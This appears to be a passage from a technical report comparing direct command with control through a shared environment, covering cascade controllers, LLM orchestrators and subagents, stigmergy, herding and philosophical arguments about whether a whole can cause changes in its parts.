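# Control through a shared environment in multi-level agents, and whether it is a distinct kind of control architecture

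## Commands, changed environments and the meaning of "level"

An agent is anything that senses and acts, and companies, chemical plants and groups of AI programs all contain agents that steer other agents. A manager who wants a worker to leave the building by the left-hand corridor can tell the worker to take it, or can lock the right-hand corridor and say nothing. Either way the worker walks out on the left, and somebody watching only the exit could not tell which the manager had done.

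The instruction fails if the worker mishears it or refuses, whereas the lock fails if the worker waits for someone with a key or a cleaner opens the door ten minutes later. The lock also affects everyone who comes down the hall, including people the manager didn't want to redirect. The worker doesn't need to know that a manager exists, but the manager has to be right about what people do when they find a door shut.

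Biology and multi-agent software both have cases that resemble the locked door. It is disputed whether these cases form a separate architecture or are commands described differently, and the answer depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

### Control, influence and two kinds of level

To control a variable is to bring it to a chosen value and keep it there despite disturbances. Influence is any effect, chosen or not. A manager who locks the corridor once and goes home has only influenced the worker. A manager who checks which way people are walking and relocks the door whenever somebody opens it is controlling their route. A spoken instruction is also only influence if the manager never checks its effect. A colleague who stacks boxes in the right-hand corridor influences people too, by sending them left without having chosen to. Almost anything that shares a space with something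 else influences it, so establishing control also requires identifying a variable, a chosen value for it, and an agent that acts on the difference between the variable's current value and the chosen one.

The upper agent is the one that steers and the lower agent is the one it steers, whatever their relative size or power. These terms suggest levels, but "level" can mean either a level of composition or a rank, which are easy to confuse. A level of composition is a place in a part-whole order, in which cells make up a tissue and tissues make up an organism. A rank is a place in an order of authority, such as that of a manager over a worker, and neither has to be part of the other. Evolving Thoughts' *on hierarchies*, a blog essay, makes much the same distinction between inclusion hierarchies, in which groups sit inside groups as in the classification of species, and control hierarchies. Dewey,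 in an online guide to systems theory, points out that a map of a system's physical parts will look different from a map of its information flows, and that the two do not contradict each other if both are accurate.

An organisation can have both kinds of level. A department consists of its workers, while the head of department ranks above them without containing them. When the head steers a worker, one agent acts on a separate agent. The claim that the department as a whole steers the worker is much stranger and needs its own argument, because the department is partly made up of the worker it is supposed to act on.

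Control engineers mostly use "level" to mean rank. *Multi-Agent Model Predictive Control* (2009), a survey of controllers that plan ahead, describes a hierarchy in which higher agents provide targets for lower ones and only the lowest agents control the physical system. Levels that differ in rank often differ in time scale too. In *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022), the upper-level controllers run on a larger time scale than the ones below and plan further ahead. Simulation modellers sometimes mean something more like a region of the environment, rather than composition or rank. In *Engineering hierarchical complex systems* (2012), an agent belongs to a level if part of its physical state belongs to that level's state, so it can belong to several levels or to none. Belonging to a level in this sense doesn't put an agent above another.

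### Direct command: the cascade controller

Direct command is control by a signal that is addressed to the lower agent and sets its goal, target value or action. A clear example from process engineering is cascade control, in which one feedback controller sets the target value of another.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006) describe a plant that preheats a feed stream with hot oil. The goal is to keep the stream at a steady temperature as it leaves the heat exchanger. In the simplest design, one controller compares this exit temperature with its set point (the target value) and adjusts the oil valve. Other, larger users draw oil from the same pipe, so its pressure swings often. When the pressure drops, less oil flows, and the controller reacts only after the stream has cooled.

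The cascade design adds a flow meter and an inner controller. The inner controller holds the oil flow at a set point by moving the valve. The outer controller still measures the temperature of the stream, but it now adjusts the inner controller's set point instead of moving the valve. If the supply pressure drops, the inner controller opens the valve and the flow recovers before the stream cools.

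The outer controller sends a single number, the oil flow it requires, to one inner controller over a dedicated connection. The inner controller obeys if the measured flow matches that number, whether or not the stream is warm enough. In the basic scheme, the inner controller doesn't need to report back, because the outer controller reads the stream's temperature with its own sensor. Feedback therefore travels through the oil and metal, but this is still direct command because the instruction travels as a dedicated signal.

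The lecture notes' algebra gives "obeying" an exact sense. They use functions of frequency, but for slow changes plain numbers will do, with every quantity measured as a departure from its normal value:

flow = (D × disturbance + K × set point) / (1 + L)

Here D is how far a disturbance would move the flow if there were no inner controller. K is the combined gain of the inner controller, the valve and the pipe, or how strongly they turn a change of set point into a change of flow. L is K multiplied by the gain of the flow sensor. When L is 9, the inner controller reduces the effect of a disturbance to a tenth. As L grows, the disturbance term shrinks towards zero and the flow approaches the set point (if the sensor reads in the same units). On this reading, the output of a perfectly obedient lower agent depends only on the command.

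Engineers can stack the arrangement. In the notes' three-level example, a controller for chemical composition sets the target of a temperature controller, which sets the target of a flow controller. Each added layer depends on the one beneath it. If an operator switches the outer controller to manual, the inner one still holds a constant set point, but switching the inner controller to manual leaves the outer one with no control over its variable, as the trade site Instrumentation Tools explains in *Cascade Control*. Some designs assume that this will not happen. *A hierarchical control framework for autonomous decision-making systems* (2024), for example, concentrates on high-level decisions and assumes that the low-level controller carries out commands perfectly.

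A command need not be a set point. In *Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of the online AI textbook at artint.info, the top layer of a delivery robot sends the middle layer a target position and a limit on the number of steps. The middle layer steers around obstacles and reports whether the robot has arrived. In the textbook's code, the top layer moves on to the next location on its list once the steps run out, even if the robot hasn't arrived, so the report can have very little effect.

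The traffic-signal review lists three ways an upper controller can guide a lower one: by giving it predictions, constraining its actions or setting it a target to optimise. Constraints resemble the locked corridor, but the lower controller has to receive and apply a constraint, whereas a locked door stops a worker who has received no message. Predictions fit neither the definition of direct command nor that of control through a shared environment, because a forecast goes to a particular controller but sets no goal, target or action.

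### The orchestrator and its subagents

Language-model systems now routinely use direct command. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a lead agent, or orchestrator, that splits a user's question into subtasks and starts a subagent for each. A subagent is another running copy of a language model with its own context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The lead sends each subagent a written assignment, which Anthropic says needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The subagents send back findings, and the lead decides whether to assign more work.

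So far this matches the cascade, but it is much less clear whether a subagent has obeyed. At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each had arguably followed the instruction. The lead had no equivalent of a flow meter to check this, so it had to judge from the findings themselves. It also could not correct the subagents midway, because in the version that Anthropic described it waited for a whole batch to finish, whereas the outer controller in a cascade can change the set point at any moment.

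A hierarchy can fail even when its lower levels obey every command. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, observes that if the high-level controller commits to dividing the task poorly, the hierarchy can carry out the wrong plan efficiently. This pattern is still the usual starting point. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends it for most uses, and the company's programming tool, Claude Code, works this way.

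### Environment-mediated control and stigmergy

In environment-mediated control, the upper agent affects the lower agent only by changing something both share, so a manager who locks a door and also phones the worker is using both forms of control at once. The medium is the part of the shared environment that carries the effect, which in the opening case is the corridor and its doors. A trace is a change left in the medium that can affect a later action. The lower agent's response rule is its own mapping from what it senses to what it does, such as trying the other door when it finds one locked.

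The related idea of stigmergy has a longer literature. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites' building work prompts further building. Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* generalises it to any work that leaves a trace in the environment which stimulates more work, by the same agent or by others. Under this definition, coordination requires no planning, control or direct interaction. Wikipedia is a standard example, since editors correct what they find on the page without anyone assigning the corrections.

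Stigmergy is therefore coordination but not yet control. In *Stigmergy*, a later essay for general readers, Heylighen locates the intelligence of such systems in the interaction between agents and their surroundings, and explicitly not in a controller above them. Stigmergy provides a route by which one agent's action can affect another. Environment-mediated control needs that kind of route and also an upper agent with a target value.

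*Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (Paredes García, 2026) describes a stigmergic system by the possible states of its medium and a rule for how each action updates that state. For each agent, it specifies what the agent observes of the medium, a condition under which it becomes active, and a response. One agent's action changes the medium. Another agent observes the changed medium and, if its activation condition holds, selects a response, which changes the medium again. This loop requires no message channel between agents, though a real system may have one.

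Applied to the corridor, and leaving the activation condition aside, this gives

worker's action = R(O(U(m, a)))

where m is the state of the doors, a is what the manager does to them, U is the update rule, O is what the worker observes and R is the worker's response rule. The manager chooses a and has to take R as it is. Nothing in the formalism says which state of the doors is the desirable one. A model of control has to add that, along with some rule by which the manager picks a in order to get there.

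The AI textbook defines each layer of a hierarchical controller as a function of its memory, the percepts from the layer below and the commands from the layer above. Under direct command, then, the lower agent's action has the form R(observations, command). Control through a shared environment has no command argument, and that is the only formal difference between the two. A sceptic may object that the lower agent also observes the command, so separating the two inputs is only a choice of notation. This objection has some force, so the definition alone is not enough to sort the harder cases.

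### Four marks

Four working criteria help to sort them. They are for comparing the cases in the rest of the report and are not an established test. A case can meet some of them and not others.

1. No channel is reserved for the message.
2. The medium has dynamics of its own.
3. Other agents write to the same medium.
4. The lower agent follows its own response rule and gets no reward for obeying.

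Whether a channel is reserved depends on its function rather than its physical form. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a feature that lets several Claude sessions work as a team. Each agent has a mailbox, which is an ordinary file on disk. Other agents write to that file, so physically they are changing a shared environment. But the mailbox is still a reserved channel, because the file belongs to one named recipient and the software removes any entry that does not fit the message format. The team also has a task list on the same disk, from which any member can claim the next free task. A member who claims a task this way has not received it through a reserved channel. If the lead instead assigns the task to a named member, the lead is using the list to post a command.

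A medium has its own dynamics if it changes while nobody acts on it, as ant trails do when they evaporate. Paredes García represents this with a decay operator, a function applied to the medium after each action. The operator separates the change an agent makes from the weakening, expiry or forgetting that the medium adds. In many digital stores the operator does nothing, and a trace stays the same until somebody alters it. Dynamics matter to an upper agent because the change it made may have altered or disappeared by the time the lower agent encounters it.

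When others also write to the shared environment, the upper agent's trace reaches the lower agent mixed with theirs. These writers may include the lower agents themselves, or a cleaner with a key. The heat exchanger also has a shared medium, the oil supply, on which larger users draw. In the cascade, the inner controller cancels the disturbances those users cause, and the command travels by a separate line. Under environment-mediated control, the command, if it can be called that, would have to travel through the same oil supply that those users disturb.

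The last mark concerns the lower agent, not the route. The inner controller of a cascade is designed to close the gap between flow and set point. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a family of learning systems in which a manager agent communicates goals to worker agents. Training can reward those agents for reaching the goals. By contrast, the worker who finds a locked door turns left to get home and isn't rewarded for turning left. An upper agent facing such a worker can't rely on training or design to align the worker's response with its wishes, so it has to know or discover the rule behind that response.

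This mark can vary independently of the other three. A person who shouts at a cat has a reserved channel, but the cat has no stake in obeying. An engineer could also train a robot to respond to floor markings and reward it for doing so. Grouping the four marks is therefore a choice, made because together they cover what an upper agent loses when it gives up a direct line to an agent built to obey.

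The marks measure how far a case is from a command, not whether it meets the definition of environment-mediated control. The spoken instruction, the cascade and the orchestrator have none of them. The claimable task list has two, since it reserves no channel for a recipient and team members can add tasks to it themselves. It lacks the others because it does not change between actions and the models reading it have been trained to follow instructions. Even the locked corridor has only three, because a lock has almost no dynamics, but it still meets the definition provided that the manager keeps checking.

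### What "distinct" could mean

Calling environment-mediated control a distinct kind of architecture could mean that it is physically built differently, has different formal properties, or places different demands on the engineer. People who disagree about whether it is distinct may be using the word in different senses.

Physical make-up is the weakest basis for calling control through a shared environment a distinct kind of architecture. A mailbox and a task list can sit on the same disk, and a wire can carry a set point or a reading from a shared sensor. If the distinction depended on physical parts, the answer would change with every implementation and would not be very informative.

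A difference in formal properties would mean that something holds of every system of one kind and fails for the other, however engineers build them. The test is whether any system of one kind can be rewritten as a system of the other without losing anything that matters. Paredes García gives a precise version of this test for two media, which are response-equivalent if, whenever both represent the same situation, the same agents become active and select the same responses, up to a common vocabulary for the actions. Two systems with nothing physical in common can meet this definition. Paredes García also proves that one step is enough to break the equivalence where an action depends on how fresh a trace is. These results compare shared media with each other, not with a command line, so they supply a method for the question but don't answer it.

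The two kinds of system would place different demands on the engineer if they needed different specifications, tests and monitoring. This can be true even if a translation between them exists, just as two programs can compute the same function while one is far harder to check. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns looks like evidence for such a difference. It lists the orchestrator with subagents separately from shared state, where agents read and write a common store, and describes different failures for each. An orchestrator becomes an information bottleneck, and details are lost as findings pass through it. Agents on a shared store can fall into loops, each responding to what the other has just written, so the designer has to supply a stopping condition.

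However, the comparison changes two things at once, because Anthropic's shared-state pattern adds a shared store and also removes the central coordinator. Some of the problems Anthropic describes, such as agents pursuing contradictory approaches, may come from the missing coordinator and have little to do with the store. Isolating the environment's contribution would require keeping the upper agent and changing only how it influences the lower ones.

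## How one agent controls another by changing what surrounds it

Suppose the manager still wants the worker to leave by the left-hand corridor but can't speak to them and can only change the building. According to *Emergence Explained*, if an entity's behaviour depends on the state of its environment, changing that state can change the behaviour. Control also requires repeated checking and correcting, so the process is a loop.

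### The loop, step by step

1. The upper agent writes, meaning that it changes the medium.
2. The change persists or decays.
3. The lower agent senses the medium as it now is.
4. The lower agent responds according to its own response rule.
5. The upper agent senses the result and writes again. If the lower agent's response also changed the medium, the lower agent has written too.

The corridor formula, R(O(U(m, a))), used the update rule U, each agent's observation O and its response rule R. Paredes García's full specification, S = (M, A, I, U, O, P, R), also includes the sets of medium states M, actions A and agents I, and each agent's activation condition P. P is 1 or 0 depending on what the agent observes, and when it is 0 the agent does nothing. If the medium fades, the decay operator D acts after the update, so the next state is D(U(m, a)).

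U covers only admissible pairs of state and action. While the right-hand door is locked, walking through it is not an admissible action, even if the worker's response rule selects it. An upper agent can therefore change either what the lower agent observes, for instance by putting up a sign, or which of the lower agent's actions take effect, for instance by locking the door.

None of the seven items identifies an agent as the upper one. The manager is a member of I and has an O, a P and an R, like every other agent. It counts as the upper agent only because its responses are meant to bring something the worker does to a chosen value.

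Because traces in the environment persist, a lower agent can respond to one hours after the upper agent wrote it and left. Krishnan (2026), in *Stigmergic optimal transport*, describes persistent traces as turning the environment into a distributed memory that links agents' actions across space and time. The agents in that model lay and follow chemical trails, sensing only what is nearby, and their paths through uneven terrain settle towards the quickest ones. This is coordination rather than control, because no agent picked those routes. Persistence can work against an upper agent, because a trace keeps prompting responses after the reason for it has gone.

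### A hundred agents and one signal

An example with invented numbers shows what this kind of control involves. The medium is a single signal of strength m. At each step m loses 10% of its strength and then the upper agent adds s:

next m = 0.9 × m + s

The signal stops changing when the loss equals the addition, which happens at m = 10s. (An agent that read the signal just before each addition would find 9s, so the order of the steps matters slightly.) Each of 100 lower agents reads m and acts with probability

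m² / (m² + 100)

With s = 1, the signal settles at 10, the probability of acting is 100/200, and 50 agents act on average. The upper agent wants 80 to act, so it doubles s to 2. The signal takes a while to settle at 20, where the probability is 400/500.

| Steps after the change | Signal m | Agents acting, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 55 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 67 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 73 |
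| 22 | 19.0 | 78 |

The signal comes within 5% of its new level after 22 steps. An upper agent that knew the decay rate could avoid some of this delay by adding 11 once, which takes the signal from 10 straight to 20, and then going back to adding 2. It cannot speed up a decrease in the same way, because it can only add. Even if it stops adding, the signal takes seven steps to fall from 20 to below 10.

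Now suppose a third party starts adding 0.5 a step for reasons of its own. The signal rises to 25 and about 86 agents act. An upper agent that can read m will notice and cut its own contribution to 1.5. If it can only count how many agents act, it has to average about ten counts before the difference stands out. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4, so a single count of 86 is unremarkable when the average is 80. If the third party adds more than 2 a step, more than 80 agents will act even if the upper agent adds nothing.

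The lower agents may also change the signal. If every agent that acts adds 0.01 to it, as ants reinforce a trail by walking it, then setting s = 1 causes about 75 agents to act instead of 50. An upper agent that knew the response rule perfectly but overlooked this effect would overshoot its target by about 50%.

The example doesn't strictly fit Paredes García's framework, which excludes randomised responses. It would fit if each lower agent instead had a fixed threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, and acted whenever m²/(m² + 100) exceeded its threshold. The averages would stay the same, but the same 80 agents would act every time.

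With direct command, the upper agent would send "act" to 80 of the agents. The instruction would arrive at once, and exactly 80 would act, assuming they obey. The upper agent could also choose which 80. The third party's additions would make no difference, because agents following an order don't need to read m. But direct command requires a working line to each recipient, an up-to-date list of who is there, and agents that obey. The signal needs no list. If half of the lower agents leave, 80% of the rest still act, which meets the target if it was a proportion but not if it was 80 agents.

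### When the environment settles the result

In the signal example, nothing stops a lower agent from doing what it has selected, but in the corridor example, the worker selects the right-hand door, tries the handle and can't open it. Simulation modellers represent this gap between attempt and outcome with the influence-reaction model, which *IRM4MLS* (Morvan, Veremme and Dupont, 2013) extends to systems with several levels.

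In the influence-reaction model, an agent only proposes a change, called an influence. The environment also contributes influences, such as evaporation. A reaction function then computes the next state from the current state and all the influences. Classical AI models, in which each action directly transforms the state of the world, work badly when agents act at the same time. If one person pushes a door while another holds it shut, the result depends on both actions.

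In a model with several levels, the modeller specifies which levels can influence which others and, separately, which can perceive which others. An upper level can therefore influence a lower one without perceiving it, but, as Morvan and Jolly (2012) point out in *Multi-level agent-based modeling with the Influence Reaction principle*, feedback control requires both. Levels can also run on different clocks, provided that no agent perceives the future or influences the past.

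Morvan and Jolly demonstrate the idea on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In their version, each cell is an agent that counts its living neighbours, decides whether to be alive at the next step, and submits that decision as an influence. In ordinary Life, the reaction function applies every influence.

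They first had the reaction function ignore a dying cell's request with a fixed probability, which kept some cells alive that would have died. Nothing measured the board, so this was influence and not control. In a second experiment they added controllers, each responsible for one region of the board, with the job of holding the density of living cells there at a target. Each controller uses proportional feedback, meaning that its output is a constant multiple of the error:

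command = k × (target density − actual density)

For every living cell due to die under Life's rules, the reaction function draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the cell alive if the command is larger. With a target of 0.3 and k = 3, the command in a region where the density has dropped to 0.2 is 0.3, which prevents about 30% of the deaths. At the target, the command is zero and Life runs as usual. Above the target, the command is negative and has no effect, because the controller can prevent deaths but can't cause them. Like the upper agent that could only add to the signal, the controller has to wait for the medium to decline on its own, and cells in Life do tend to die out.

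This very simple controller worked well when Morvan and Jolly chose a suitable value of k. When k was too low, the board missed the target density. When it was too high, the density oscillated around the target and the reaction function overrode too many of the cells' own decisions.

The name "command" is misleading here, because no cell ever reads the value the formula assigns to it. Only the reaction function uses that value, and each cell perceives its neighbours, remembers and decides exactly as it did before. Like the lock, the controller changes the result of the cell's choice without changing the choice itself. Overruling a decision this way is more coercive than giving an order, but it still isn't a command, because a command works by serving as an input to the lower agent's decision.

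### How much the medium can carry

If the medium is the only path from the upper agent to the lower one, its capacity limits what the upper agent can bring about. Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let X be the upper agent's action, M the state of the medium when the lower agent reads it, and Y the lower agent's action. Then

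I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M) ≤ H(M)

H(M) is the entropy of the medium, or the uncertainty about its state. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the medium can be in. The lower agent works out Y from M, perhaps with some randomness of its own, so Y cannot contain more information about X than M does.

In the signal example, suppose the lower agents can distinguish 16 signal strengths. Each reading then carries at most 4 bits, which is enough to set roughly how many agents act. But specifying which 80 of 100 agents act takes about 69 bits, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them. The upper agent would have to vary the signal over at least 18 successive readings, and the lower agents would have to know how to decode the sequence, so the signal would effectively be a message.

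Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured such a flow in simulation in *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*. A sender moved around a grid with a box it could push. They loaded the sender's memory with a random value, let it move for 15 steps, removed it, and then put a receiver on the grid for another 15 steps. The receiver's starting position and memory were independent of the sender's, so only the box's position could carry the value from one to the other. They then evolved pairs of sender and receiver over 1,000 generations to transmit as much of the value as possible.

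When the sender started from a random place, the best pairs transmitted at most one bit, though the largest memories held about 3.5 bits. Pairs did better when the sender always started from the same place. Some receivers also gained information about where the sender had started, which the experiment did not reward. An upper agent that writes to a shared medium may likewise reveal more than it intended.

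The bound holds only if nothing else connects the two agents. If a manager and a worker both go home at five because they see the same clock, their actions share information that neither sent. Klyubin and colleagues ruled this out by making the loaded value independent of everything else in the system, so that any information about it in the receiver must have come from the sender.

### Holding the medium fixed

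In Paredes García's notation, the lower agent's action is R(O(m)). The upper agent's action does not appear in this expression, so it can matter only by changing the medium m. We can test whether the medium is the only path by holding it fixed and varying what the upper agent does. If it is the only path, the lower agent's behaviour will not change, or, if the response rule R is random, the probabilities of its actions will not change.

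In the signal example, an experimenter could hold m at 20 by topping it up or draining it after each write, while the upper agent adds nothing, then 1, then 5. If the upper agent influences the lower agents only through m, about 80 of them should act throughout. The average over 100 steps would normally stay within one agent of 80, so an average of 85 when the upper agent adds 5 would be strong evidence of a second path, perhaps because some lower agents can see the upper agent directly. The experimenter should also vary m while the upper agent does nothing, because lower agents that ignored everything would pass the first test too.

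Two things complicate the test. Morvan and colleagues distinguish agents that act on present perceptions from agents with memory, and for an agent with memory the experimenter has to hold the medium's whole history fixed. The medium includes anything the agent can read, even the time stamp on a trace. The experimenter also has to measure what the lower agents attempt, because outcomes can change when decisions don't. If an experimenter freezes the Life board and changes a regional controller's output, every cell makes the same decision as before, but a different number of cells survive.

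A file used as a mailbox also passes the test, because the recipient does the same thing if the sender changes but the file's contents don't. The test therefore identifies which path carries the effect, but not whether that path is a channel for commands.

### Steering a controller by disturbing it

The lower agents in the signal example have no goals, only a curve that relates the signal to their chance of acting, and an upper agent has to learn that curve. A lower agent that is itself a controller can be easier to steer. The reason comes from perceptual control theory, which the control engineer William T. Powers developed to explain human behaviour. According to the theory, people act to keep what they perceive close to a reference value. The Psychologist contrasts this with stimulus and response using the example of a sugary meal, which disturbs the blood glucose level that the body is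 regulating. The body does whatever brings glucose back to its reference value, rather than reacting in a fixed way.

Powers's best-known illustration is the "Parable of the Rubber Bands", which Closed Loop, a periodical on the theory, traces to his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Two people each hold one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together in the middle. One of them, the participant, has to keep the knot over a mark on the table. When the experimenter pulls the other end to the right, the participant's hand moves left. With identical bands the knot sits halfway between the hands:

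knot = (participant's hand + experimenter's hand) / 2

To keep the knot on the mark, the participant must hold their hand as far from it as the experimenter's hand is, on the opposite side. An experimenter who wants the participant's hand 10 cm to the left of the mark therefore only has to pull 10 cm to the right. The participant need not notice the steering, because from their point of view the task is going well.

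The experimenter needs to know only which variable the participant is controlling, its target, and the physics of the bands, not how the participant's muscles or reflexes work. The better the participant is at the task, the more exactly the experimenter can place the hand. The method fails if the participant stops trying to control the knot, can't reach far enough, or starts to care where the hand is.

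The opening case works the same way. The worker wants to get home, the locked door is a disturbance, and turning left cancels it.

There are two ways to influence the inner controller of the cascade, which holds the oil flow at its set point by moving a valve. The outer controller can command it by changing the set point, which changes the flow. Someone with access to the supply could instead disturb it by raising the oil pressure. The inner controller would then close the valve a little to keep the flow where it was, so whoever sets the pressure can move the valve while barely changing the flow. A command changes the value that the lower agent maintains, whereas a disturbance changes what the agent has to do to maintain it. An upper agent therefore needs a command to control the flow, but it can control the valve's position through a disturbance alone.

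### Herding

An agent can also change another's surroundings just by being there. A sheepdog leaves nothing behind for the sheep to respond to later, and its effect largely ends when it goes away. But an agent's position can still carry information. In another of Klyubin and colleagues' simulations, the researchers wiped an agent's memory halfway through, and the agent recovered some of what it had lost from its own position.

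Han, Li and Guo (2010), in *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents*, asked how to steer a group whose members' rules cannot be changed, such as a flock of birds near an airport. They took a standard model of flocking, in which every agent moves at the same speed and repeatedly turns to the average direction of all agents within a certain radius, itself included. They added one agent that they controlled, called a shill, which the others treat as an ordinary neighbour.

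The flock starts with headings anywhere from 0° up to, but not including, 180°, and the aim is to turn every agent to 180°. At each step the shill goes to the agent whose heading is furthest from the target and takes a heading a fixed angle closer to 180° than that agent's. Once the remaining gap is smaller than this angle, the shill points at exactly 180°. It can't do so from the start because, if an agent and all its ordinary neighbours are heading at 0°, a shill pointing the opposite way only shortens the sum of their velocities and doesn't turn the agent.

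When ten agents are all heading at 0° and the shill heads at 90°, the average direction shifts by about 5.7°. With a hundred agents, it shifts by about 0.6°. Han and colleagues prove that this influence is enough to make the whole group converge on 180°, whatever its size, speed, sensing radius and starting positions.

The proof assumes that the shill knows every agent's exact position and heading, knows the rule they follow, and can jump to any position from one step to the next. It also assumes there is no noise. Han and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the flocking model describes real birds. The theorem therefore shows that one agent can turn a group without giving any orders, but it doesn't show that one robot bird could clear a runway of birds.

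*Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026) reviews work on shepherding, in which a few controllable agents, the herders, drive many uncontrolled ones towards a goal region. Each herder picks a target, typically the uncontrolled agent furthest from the goal among those it can sense, and moves in behind it. The minimum number of herders needed grows more slowly than the herd. For a herd of N agents, it scales as N^α, with α below 1. If α were 0.5, a herd 100 times as large would need 10 times as many herders. Below a critical density, however, the herd becomes harder to control.

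Feedback matters as much here as it did for the manager who kept relocking the door. In a related model, leaders steer followers by repelling them. When there were disturbances, leaders that adjusted their plan to where the followers actually were cut the remaining error by up to 90% compared with a plan fixed in advance. The guarantees for these results mostly apply to a description that treats the population as a continuous density. di Bernardo names the errors that arise in translating between that density and a finite number of agents as the leading open problem.

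Direct and environment-mediated control can also be combined within one group. In *Stochastic Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Swarms* (2016), a controller broadcasts a signal that only a random subset of agents receives. Those agents add the signal to their ordinary rule of motion and temporarily become leaders, without knowing the state of the rest. The leaders have received something close to a command, while the other agents only see their neighbours change course.

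## Whether a whole can control its own parts

Biologists say that a tissue controls its cells and that a body controls its organs. A tissue consists largely of cells, so the upper agent would contain the lower one. By contrast, a manager is separate from the worker who finds the door locked, and a sheepdog is separate from the flock it drives. If nothing can act on its own parts, many biological examples of "multi-level" control need another description.

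### Craver and Bechtel's argument

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that a whole cannot cause changes in its own parts. They have in mind levels of mechanisms, which are one kind of level of composition. A thing is at a lower level than another if it is a working component of something the other does. The eye turns light into nerve signals, for example. The retina is a component of that process, the light-sensitive cells called rods are components of the retina, and light-absorbing molecules are components of the rods. Their argument has five steps:

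1. A cause and its effect are distinct, which means that they do not overlap and neither implies the other.
2. A whole overlaps its parts, so it is not distinct from them.
3. If a whole and its part affected each other at the same instant, each would have to wait for the other.
4. If the effects took time, whole and part would each be a cause of the other, whereas a cause normally produces its effect and not the reverse.
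5. Ordinary causation between parts, combined with the part-whole relation, accounts for every intelligible case, so nobody needs causation between levels.

One requirement is that a cause be distinct from its effect. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that speaking a whole sentence does not cause you to speak its first half. Some philosophers also hold that a cause has to pass something on to its effect. A billiard ball can pass momentum to another ball by hitting it, but it cannot hit its own left half, and its momentum already includes that half's.

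Craver and Bechtel illustrate the last step with an example. When Hal starts a tennis match, his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Hal's playing tennis partly consists of nerve signals arriving at his muscles. Those signals make the muscle cells contract, which uses up a molecule that stores energy, and a product of that reaction allows the cells to break down more glucose. All the causation is between parts of Hal, even though it is natural to say that Hal as a whole changed what his cells were doing. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causation and composition a mechanistically mediated effect, and they don't mind if people call it top-down causation for short.

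### A tissue and its cells

Suppose a sheet of 1,000 cells stops growing when it becomes crowded and starts again when a wound opens a gap, so its density keeps returning to about the same value. The density is controlled, and it is a property of the whole sheet. It seems reasonable to say that the crowded sheet stops cell 57 from dividing.

Craver and Bechtel's method divides this into three claims. First, the sheet's crowding consists of the positions of its cells, including cell 57. Second, other cells cause cell 57 to stop dividing by pressing on it or releasing a substance that reaches it. Third, cell 57's stopping is a small part of the sheet's ceasing to grow. Only the second claim is causal. The other 999 cells are distinct from cell 57, so they can act on it without breaking any of the rules above.

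The same analysis of cell 58 gives a different group of 999 other cells, which includes cell 57. The sheet therefore has as many candidate upper agents as it has cells, and none of them is the whole sheet. Each cell is the lower agent in one of these relationships and a small part of the upper agent in all the others.

It is easy to mistake composition for causation here because both can appear in the same equation. If x₁ is the amount of the substance that cell 1 releases, and so on, then

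average release = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀) / 1000

If cell 57 releases one more unit, the average rises by 0.001. This takes no time and nothing has to travel, because the average is only a summary of the 1,000 amounts. But it takes time for cell 57 to respond to what the other cells have released, and the substance has to reach it.

A defender of whole-to-part causation could reply that the density at noon and cell 57's failure to divide at one o'clock are separate events, so the first can cause the second. Craver and Bechtel answer this with the step about asymmetry, which looks like the weakest of the five. A thermostat and a room also affect each other, but the heater still warms the room. A better answer is that something has to reach cell 57 between noon and one o'clock, and it has to come from other cells or the material around them.

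Craver and Bechtel concede that none of their arguments is decisive, and Woodward defends downward causation in *Downward Causation and Levels*. But whichever side is right, an engineer who wanted to change the sheet's density would have to find the path to the cells.

When an experimenter cuts a real sea urchin embryo in half, each half can develop into a complete animal, which makes it more tempting to describe the whole as controlling its parts. *Tissue tectonics and the multi-scale regulation of developmental timing* treats changes in the tissue as a mediator of downward causation in such cases, because an embryo that compensates for a loss must somehow sense that its overall size or shape has changed. But the embryo as a whole needn't be acting on a cell. The cut removes some of the cell's neighbours, along with the pressure they exerted and the substances they released, and the cell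 could be responding to that.

Other critics accept much of Craver and Bechtel's conclusion but object to their idea of levels. *No Levels, No Problems* (2013) argues that Craver and Bechtel give no plausible criterion for two things being at the same level, which is a problem if all causation is supposed to happen within levels. In *Levels*, Craver (2015) acknowledges that his account doesn't explain what puts two things at the same level and specifies only when they are not at different levels. The claim that causation stays within levels then means that causes and effects are not related as whole and part, which is all that the tissue example requires.

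Bechtel (2016), in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, admits that the earlier paper did not specify well enough when a group of things makes up a higher-level mechanism. This gap matters more in practice than the previous one, because without some rule for drawing the boundary of the whole, anyone can rescue or defeat a claim of top-down control by redrawing it. Bechtel proposes to identify mechanisms with modules in a network.

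### Feedback from the whole

In *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) think feedback answers the objection. They propose that the error can be measured at the level of the whole and corrected at the level of the parts.

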